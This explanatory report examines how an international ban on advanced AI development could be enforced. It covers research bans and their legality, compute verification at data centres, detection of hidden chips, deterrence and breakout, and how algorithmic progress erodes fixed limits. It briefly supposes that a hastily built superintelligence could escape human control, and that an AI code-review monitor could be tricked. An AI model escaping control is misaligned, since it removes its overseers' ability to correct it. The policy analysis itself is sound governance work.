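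Barnett's figures could underestimate or overestimate what a secret team would need. He could count only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models, which some ideas need before anyone can tell whether they work. He also left out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and all later stages of training. But the researchers had little reason to keep their experiments small, and would run smaller ones under a strict limit.

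The compute researchers used for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and chip limits would interfere with far more research. But part of the growth probably reflects laboratories having more chips, so it doesn't prove that new ideas now need more compute. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably need to add other measures, such as legal restrictions.

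### Watching the people who could do the work

People with the right skills are scarcer than small clusters. Scher estimates, from several counts made with colleagues, that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to leading AI development. Published credits for six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of top AI companies at about 5,000, allowing for companies that don't publish such lists. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Much wider definitions would include about a million employees of chip companies, or tens of millions of people with basic AI skills.

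A government could plausibly keep in touch with 50,000 researchers. But the credits for DeepSeek-V3 list only 199 people, so a state could form a secret team of that size by hiding just 0.4% of those 50,000. The team could be even smaller, since the transformer paper had only eight authors.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help one country check whether another is enforcing a research ban. A few of them prevent violations rather than detect them, but would still give other countries more confidence.

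| Target | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown suspects, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, checks on chip-design tools, checks on chip factories, signed statements from employees, registration of research plans, review before publication, education of researchers, record-keeping, tests for unexplained gains in AI models, controlled workplaces |
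| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what people use AI models for, review of training data, monitoring for forbidden experiments, limits on which models may run |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research, preventing its spread, keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone in a secret state laboratory would also need a safe way to leave, so he would offer asylum to informants and their families.

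Inspectors could monitor a declared company less intrusively by having an AI system read all its code and research documents. The system would report only suspected violations, so the inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system.

Reviewers can also check for banned research after a discovery. Suppose a team uses eight hidden H100s to find a much better training method and wants to train a powerful model with it. If the team takes its code to a large declared cluster, reviewers could see that it contains an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This would keep the team from using the method on most of the world's chips. The check fails if the team has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem, or if the method works so well that eight H100s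 are enough.

Governments could set up whistleblower channels and interviews quickly, while much of the chip monitoring needs years of development. Scher is unsure how well all this would work. Monitoring human researchers would achieve less if AI systems did most of the research.

### What American law allows

The United States already restricts some research that the government neither did nor paid for. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order an inventor not to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography, according to Scher and colleagues.

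Courts have rarely tested these powers. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech did not cover information that could destroy everyone's ability to speak. A newspaper then published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

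Other cases concern computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals court ruled for him and treated source code, the version people write and read, as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley*, a second appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) treats these rulings as a possible obstacle to a pause.

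Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find the rulings less favourable to developers. The judges in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to object code, the version a machine runs, and their decision doesn't bind other courts. The *Junger* court said that what a program does matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts have since upheld several laws that regulate what software does, even where the code might count as speech. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as a message.

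Mark and Scher argue that a rule making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the 1971 case over the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War. In the *Progressive* case, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher note that no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power existed when they wrote.

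They think a licensing system for AI models has a much better chance. It would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts might also accept evidence of future harm more readily. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

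Congress could therefore probably regulate large experiments more easily than papers about them. Of the three test cases, the theorem would have the strongest protection. The inventor of the optimiser might have a right to publish it but no right to train a leading model with it. That right to publish would leave a serious gap in a research ban, and a treaty couldn't close it, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

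A president probably could not impose the ban alone. Rinehart finds no clear presidential power to stop AI development, and Mark and Scher argue that courts would demand explicit authority from Congress because the economic stakes are so large. Even with that authority, an agency could be slow to issue rules. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, usually with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these can take eight months. If the efficiency of AI methods triples each year, it would roughly double in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from the reviews and comment period.

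### China and the European Union

The MIRI agreement would leave penalties to each country's own laws, so the same research ban could work quite differently from place to place.

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. Its secrecy law already covers science and technology, and since December 2023 its research-ethics rules have required a second expert review for some risky projects, including certain highly autonomous decision systems. China's constitution protects scientific research too, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. It would be harder for the government to convince other countries that the ban also applied to the state, because it could use its secrecy powers to hide its own laboratories.

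The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research but allows proportionate limits, and it bans human reproductive cloning. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a ban would need new legislation. The 27 member states would set most criminal penalties, and their courts might disagree about borderline work. A researcher could then move to whichever country read the rules most loosely, unless all of them accepted the Research Controls division's interpretation.

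### Would a vague ban still work?

Critics object that nobody can ban something they can't define. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 shows the difficulty. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's leading models already match people on many tasks, so a prosecutor might argue that they qualify, while a developer could point to the tasks they still do badly. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and those would be hard to identify in advance.

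The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Supporters of research bans reply that a law can change behaviour without a precise boundary. Criminal law often depends on what a person intended, which is also hard to observe. A ban could make it illegal to hire people for the stated purpose of building superintelligence. Investors would then be reluctant to fund a company that might be breaking the law, journals would turn down legally doubtful papers, and students would choose other subjects. For this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication.

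Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law. If progress fell in proportion to effort, methods would take 10 to 100 years to improve as much as they used to in one. But the first researchers in a field may contribute more than later ones, who often duplicate one another's work. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, as it follows the square root of compute in Gan's model, the same improvement would take about 3 to 10 years.

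The research that continued despite a ban might also be unusually dangerous. A ban would deter a graduate student far more than a military laboratory working under orders, so the remaining projects could be more secretive and better funded than the average project today. Scher's estimate is therefore evidence that a ban would slow the field, but only weak evidence that it would stop a determined state.

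A vague ban would also cause problems at home. It would discourage superintelligence research, but also a hospital with a new imaging method, because its lawyers couldn't be sure the work was legal. American courts also strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid. Congress could reduce both problems by reserving prison sentences for narrow, clearly defined offences, such as knowingly running a forbidden experiment. Borderline work would need only a licence, and researchers could ask for a binding answer before they started.

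Plan A's policy of open research would avoid much of the definition problem, because governments could agree on bans case by case. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author assesses AI companies at the research group METR, explains that outside scientists could see the training code and repeat any experiment. They could then object when a company broke the spirit of a rule, even if nobody had foreseen the exact case. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

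## How would cheating be detected and punished?

A country could cheat by running forbidden training in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by building one they don't know about. Until the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and it missed a secret bomb programme in Iraq that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest later verification systems have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That record is encouraging, though it would not include violations that nobody detected.

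### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared site could begin with the accounts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which the operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors check the register, then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for an hour.)

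These accounts would have to be extremely accurate under a low limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for all but 0.3% of them. With 100,000 chips, the margin shrinks to 0.03%. But the smaller data centre would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, even if it did nothing else.

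#### Telling training from ordinary use

Since accounts are unlikely to be that exact, inspectors would also want to detect training directly. The most useful sign is how much data the chips exchange. Chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text, and a rack (a cabinet of chips) that wrote 100,000 words a second would send less than one megabyte a second. When chips train a model together, they must keep sharing updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full update is about a terabyte, which takes 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second.

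Inspectors could therefore remove the fast links between racks and limit the traffic on the remaining ones. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see the operator's code. It works less well for AI that generates video, because video requires sending far more data than text. One rough calculation suggests that a limit of 10 megabytes a second might slow low-communication training methods only tenfold, although nobody has tested those methods on the largest models.

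Inspectors could combine the limit with regular memory wipes, so that no rack could build up a forbidden model over several weeks. The technique isn't ready. In an initial test, wiping one rack in a way that an outsider could verify took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

#### Re-running samples

A more direct check is to rerun samples of a reported job, as in the proof-of-learning method described earlier. In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model), Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on.

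Shavit's approach leaves a practical problem between rivals. If the United States repeats a Chinese job on its own computers, it learns Chinese secrets, but if China supplies the computers, it could rig the result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, tries to avoid the need for any chip that both countries trust:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy all the data going into and out of groups of AI chips.
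2. The taps reduce the data to hashes, the short fingerprints used in digital signatures. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. The operator stores the full data and can't alter it later without changing the hashes.
4. The foreign inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
5. Computers in a sealed room at the site repeat those jobs and report only whether they match the records and obey the rules.

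Each country supplies its own processors for the important checks, and the two sets of results must agree. The only parts both countries must trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters that copy a light signal, which either side can take apart and examine. The draft proposes this precaution because nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

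Inspectors need to re-run only a small share of jobs. If they re-run one in every thousand, an operator that slips in 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 37% chance of escaping notice, and one that slips in 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. For this to work, the rules must limit the size of each job, or the operator could hide a whole training run in one of them. Each job must also give exactly the same result when re-run, which often doesn't happen with AI software. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that its fix for this reduces performance by about 5%.

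Chips also produce errors by accident, for example when a cosmic ray changes a stored digit. False accusations will soon wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but a cheat can blame faulty hardware if they accept every excuse. The draft therefore calls for testing to learn how often each kind of error occurs, and for an agreed procedure in which the operator discloses more and more information until both sides know the cause. It leaves the details of this procedure for later.

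#### How much is ready

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could rely on such checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: many small data centres can train a model together with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. For AI in weapons, however, they expect verification to remain limited.

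Scher and Thiergart also find that most verification methods need years of research, but they think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Inspectors with enough access could make up for missing technology by counting chips, installing cameras and reading code. How soon verification could work therefore depends largely on how much access a government would accept. A military that would rather abandon the agreement than admit foreign inspectors would have to wait for better technology.

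| Method | What it would show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Declared chips stay where they are | Could start now with the owner's cooperation |
| Slow links between racks | Chips can't easily train together | Small changes to existing equipment, but uncertain against newer training methods |
| Network taps and re-running | The operator reported its jobs truthfully | Mostly ordinary parts, but no tested system |
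| A data centre that both sides trust | Sensitive jobs obey the rules | Needs years of work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim and reveal nothing else | The same, with no shared computers | Over a million times slower than the original job in one small experiment |

A design from 2025 would combine six layers of checks, each meant to catch cheating on its own. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use outside devices such as network taps and power sensors, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently miss 20% of violations, fewer than 1% get past all three. But the extra layers add very little if one corrupt official can switch off all three.

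The equipment should be cheap compared with the data centres. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, the first hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Today's largest AI projects are easy to spot, which is one of the arguments for monitoring compute in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). As the forbidden size gets smaller, the buildings start to look like any others, as figures from *How to Catch a GPU* show:

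| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Odd for a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Joshua Clymer built a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

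These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government does try, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it describes the upper end as difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods. But 1,000 H100s are enough to break MIRI's limit, so satellites would need to find sites about a tenth of the size they can reliably recognise now. Satellites are much better suited to enforcing a higher limit.

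#### Accounting for the chips

Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. If registries track all new chips from the factory, investigators only have to search for those sold earlier. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that on the order of a million of the 20 million leading AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the actual cluster would probably be much smaller because the missing chips have many different owners.

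Smuggling also suggests how many chips could disappear. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations directly support nearly 300,000.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Investigators can use such records to expose a smuggling route and decide whom to question next, but not to find out how many chips a government has in reserve.

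#### Spies and whistleblowers

Anyone who works on a secret project might also talk. Suppose it employs 200 people, each with a 1% chance every year of telling an outsider. The chance of at least one leak within a year is 87%. If the government chooses its staff so well that each has only a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to 18%, and the project has about a 37% chance of lasting five years without a leak. The 1% and 0.1% rates are invented, but they show that a careful government could greatly reduce the risk. A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. During the Second World War, Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, passed on its secrets while most of the world knew nothing about the project.

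Inspectors can combine different kinds of evidence. For example, a whistleblower might name a city, and electricity records could narrow the search to a few buildings for inspectors to visit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep illegal training secret by spreading it over many places. That conclusion assumes that governments have adopted all those methods and let inspectors follow up on the findings.

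### The AI Futures Project's model of a covert project

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power for a secret programme without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

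In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is around 1.5 million, which doesn't account for investigators finding some of the chips later. In the scenario, the secret programme has about 500,000.

This would be an enormous computer by today's standards, but open AI research would be using about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many. The AI Futures Project expects the secret programme to advance slowly because compute drives progress. If Gan's square-root rule is a rough guide, a programme with a 200th of the compute would move at about a 14th of the speed, so it would need about 14 years to match one year of open progress. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would need about eight years. Either programme would go faster if it learned better methods from outside.

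*Introducing Plan A* treats the decade or more that a covert project would need as a deadline for the whole plan. That estimate is uncertain, as members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and say that further work could improve the analysis considerably. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI work in private. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators would very likely find a programme of this size even without those inventions, but it is less sure.

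Recent smuggling is a reason for some caution about the AI Futures Project's estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 4% of a world stock of 15 million, well above the top of the project's range. The two figures measure different things, because ordinary Chinese companies probably use many of the smuggled chips, and a secret programme would have to collect them without anyone noticing. Still, the project's low estimate depends on the United States tracking chips much better than it has so far.

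### When cheating pays

Detection has to be likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what a government would gain from a secret project that succeeds, L what it would lose if others caught it, and p the chance that they catch it before it finishes. Its expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

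p > G / (G + L).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching the project to deter it. That threshold falls to 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain and rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

The longer a secret project runs, the more chances inspectors have to find it. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, it has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of staying hidden for five years. The 83% chance of being caught deters any government that values success at less than about five times the penalty. Over ten years the chance of staying hidden falls to 3%, which deters even a government that values success at 30 times the penalty. So anything that slows a secret project, including a shortage of chips, also makes it less attractive to start.

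This calculation assumes the same chance of discovery every year, which is probably too optimistic. A project that survives the first year may have survived because it is well hidden. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 55% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 30%, but about 40% of the projects last five years, and nearly all of those are careful. A government that knows it is good at keeping secrets will judge its chances by the 5% figure.

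#### If the prize is decisive

Deterrence gets much harder if a government thinks superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals permanently. If it values that dominance at 20 times the penalty, inspectors need a 95% chance of catching a five-year project to deter it, or about 46% each year. If it values dominance at 100 times the penalty, they need 60% each year. A higher penalty would help, but there is a limit to what other countries would do to a nuclear power. Nobody could punish a country that had already finished its project and gained the power it wanted.

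The penalty also has to be believable. If a government sees only a 50% chance that others would carry out their threats, it will count the penalty at half its stated size. If G and L are equal, the required chance of detection then rises from 50% to 67%.

The incentive to cheat also depends on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. If it thinks that a hastily built superintelligence would probably escape control, G may be negative, and it would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors. But two governments that both fear superintelligence could still be tempted by small violations. Each might think that most of the danger lies far beyond the agreed limit, and that going slightly over would give it a military advantage at little risk.

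#### If a country fears its rival's project

A country might also cheat because it suspects that its rival already has. Let r be the probability it gives to a successful secret project by the rival, and H the harm it would suffer from coming second. If its own project would protect it from that harm, success is worth G + r × H, and deterrence requires

p > (G + rH) / (G + rH + L).

A government with little ambition of its own might have G at 10 and L at 50, so a 17% chance of detection would deter it. If it comes to believe there is a 20% chance of a rival project that would harm it by 1,000, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 81%. The rival may notice signs of preparation and reason the same way, and both could end up cheating although neither wanted to.

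Inspections can prevent cheating by making cheaters more likely to be caught and by reassuring each country that its rival is keeping the rules. Secret intelligence provides less of this reassurance. An American satellite may deter China from cheating, but it gives the Chinese government no information about what is happening in the United States.

Governments decide how much certainty they need about compliance partly on political grounds. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could likewise end up banning only activities that are easy to detect.

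### Breakout time

A country can also expel the inspectors and openly build what the agreement forbids. To stop it, other countries have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out within the country's breakout time, which is how long it needs to finish building. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators aimed for at least a year, measured as the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

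With AI, a country that had dismantled its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them, while one that had kept its data centres would already have the hardware. If the second country broke the rules, everyone would know at once, but they might have only months to react, or less if someone had already discovered the necessary methods.

However, dismantling chips makes any that remain hidden more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about a thousandth of what open projects use for research, and its owner would face rivals with far better AI. In a world that had destroyed its chips, the same stock might be the largest AI computer anywhere, and no other country could quickly build an equal. Dismantling chips protects a regime better against an open breach but may make it more vulnerable to a secret one. Governments would have to search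 very thoroughly for missing chips before destroying their own.

Plan A relies on the balance between the two countries and on where they put their chips. Each country's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a government that broke the deal could quickly lose the machines it hoped to use. This would let others respond faster, but it does nothing about chips that are already hidden.

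### From diplomacy to force

Most violations would probably begin as suspicions. Suppose that a rival has a 2% chance of running a secret project, and that a certain pattern of chip purchases and power use appears in 80% of such cases but also in 5% of innocent ones. If the pattern appears, the chance of a secret project is still only about 25%. That is a good reason to demand an inspection and a very bad reason to bomb a building. Governments would therefore need a series of responses that become harsher as the evidence gets better:

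- They ask for an explanation in private, then demand a visit to the suspicious site.
- They publish the evidence and suspend benefits, such as chip deliveries and access to other countries' AI systems.
- They restrict trade, freeze assets and cut off the supply of equipment for chip factories.
- They sabotage the project, most likely through cyberattacks.
- They seize or destroy the hardware by force.

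The milder steps work best against small countries. Most states depend on imported chips, and some would lose much of their computing industry within a few years if the supply stopped. The United States and China are harder to punish because both can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and each can retaliate by withholding goods the other needs. Sanctions also tend to take years to work, which is too slow if breakout takes months.

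Sabotage is faster but may achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. An attack on a data centre might delay a training run by weeks or months, but the operator could resume it from saved copies unless the attackers also destroyed the chips.

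Some supporters of a halt think force must be available as a last resort. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let members sabotage or destroy the hardware of a country that was developing superintelligence, even if that country had never joined. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions. Supporters argue that a clear threat, made in advance, should rarely have to be carried out. According to one theory of deterrence, major powers would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance even without a treaty. If so, an agreement would at least give them inspections and a chance to talk before anyone attacked.

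The main objection is that threats of force could start the war they are meant to prevent. A government under attack may not know whether the attackers want to destroy one data centre or to disarm it completely, and the same data centre may serve its hospitals and its army. The attackers could also be wrong about the cheating, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction it did not have. Even a successful attack can lead a government to continue its programme in secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on a bomb, and some historians think the attack was a large part of the reason.

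A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. If the United States or China cheated, the other could more credibly threaten to leave the agreement and resume its own AI development. That would deter a country that expected to lose the resulting race, but not one whose secret project had already put it ahead. A victim that believed such a race could end in disaster would also expect to hurt itself by starting one, and the cheat might count on its reluctance.

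## How quickly would better methods and hardware wear the limits down?

A fixed limit on FLOP protects less each year, even if nobody cheats. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, then after t years a run at the limit can achieve what would have taken g^t times as much computing at the start. At g = 3, the historical rate in the earlier examples, that multiple reaches 3^10, or about 59,000, after ten years. At g = 1.2, it reaches only about six.

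| g | Worth of a fixed threshold after ten years | Time until a run at MIRI's limit matches the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 times as much | 34 years |
| 2 | 1,000 times | 9 years |
| 3 | 59,000 times | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 10 billion times | 2.7 years |

The last column is based on Grok 4, which took 500 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 4 hasn't caused a catastrophe, so these dates only show how fast the limit loosens. It could take much longer for the limit to become dangerously loose.

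The rule on small clusters loosens in the same way. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, running continuously at 40% of that speed, would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. (MIRI's shorter times, a week and two years, assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% of peak speed.) At g = 3, nobody would start a five-year run, because a team that waited 18 months for better methods would then need less than a year and would finish about two and a half years from the start of the wait. After a little over four years, an 18-day run would achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today.

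A cluster limit lowered to keep pace would fall below a single H100 in two and a half years at g = 3, or in 15 years at g = 1.2.

### How fast have methods improved?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which puts g a little under 3. The uncertainty range for g is about 1.8 to 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold.

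Prices offer a partial check. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement with the rate for training may be a coincidence, since the two costs can fall for different reasons.

Newer estimates are higher and less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. It then estimates how much capability extra computing adds by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share the same methods and differ mainly in computing. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time computing grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each year, the leading models also gained 0.297 points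 that extra computing couldn't explain. Getting that gain from computing alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much computing, so g is about 6. But the three families give central values of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it tracks the least computing power that any developer had used to reach that level, from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can greatly distort the result. The author expected a 20-fold decline the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would lie between 2 and 200.

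In the comments on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic attributed the high figures to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing. The critic withdrew the point after the author left both out and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests and newer models use more computing when they run. Even so, the critic's forecast for one DeepSeek model implied a 13-fold improvement within a year.

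The MIRI figure measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can use less computing to reproduce something a leading model can already do. The two estimates by Ho's teams are closer to measuring progress by the leaders themselves. Catch-up matters more for a chip limit, because the danger is that a small cluster will be able to do what once took a large one. But catch-up partly depends on the leaders, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training computing. Under a halt, the existing large models could still be used for distillation, but nobody could lawfully train better ones. Gains from distillation would therefore probably level off as small models approached the best existing models.

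Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which presents its author's personal views, collects estimates of how fast methods improve. Their error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's rough best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He co-wrote one of the earlier estimates and accepts that it wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. One critic argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

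### Why a cap might slow progress in methods

All these estimates come from years when developers were rapidly increasing the computing they used, so they may not apply under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and found that together these reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

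Most of the missing gains seem to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the larger models of 2023 gives a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divided computing between bigger models and more data.

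A developer that switched to transformers and then only built bigger ones would seem to be improving its methods every year. Measured against LSTMs, the improvement would be about 63% a year, even though nobody had invented anything new. A cap on training would end this part of the progress immediately, because nobody could lawfully build the bigger models.

The gain in the small models was under 100-fold in 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit would match the Grok 4 run after 15 years instead of six.

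A ban on large experiments would also make some improvements harder to discover. An idea that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small test, and many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones. A secret team that wanted to be sure an idea worked at scale would need more chips, which, as Scher points out, would make the team easier to detect. Barnett's finding that about half of recent innovations needed fewer than eight H100s therefore covers only part of the computing power that progress requires.

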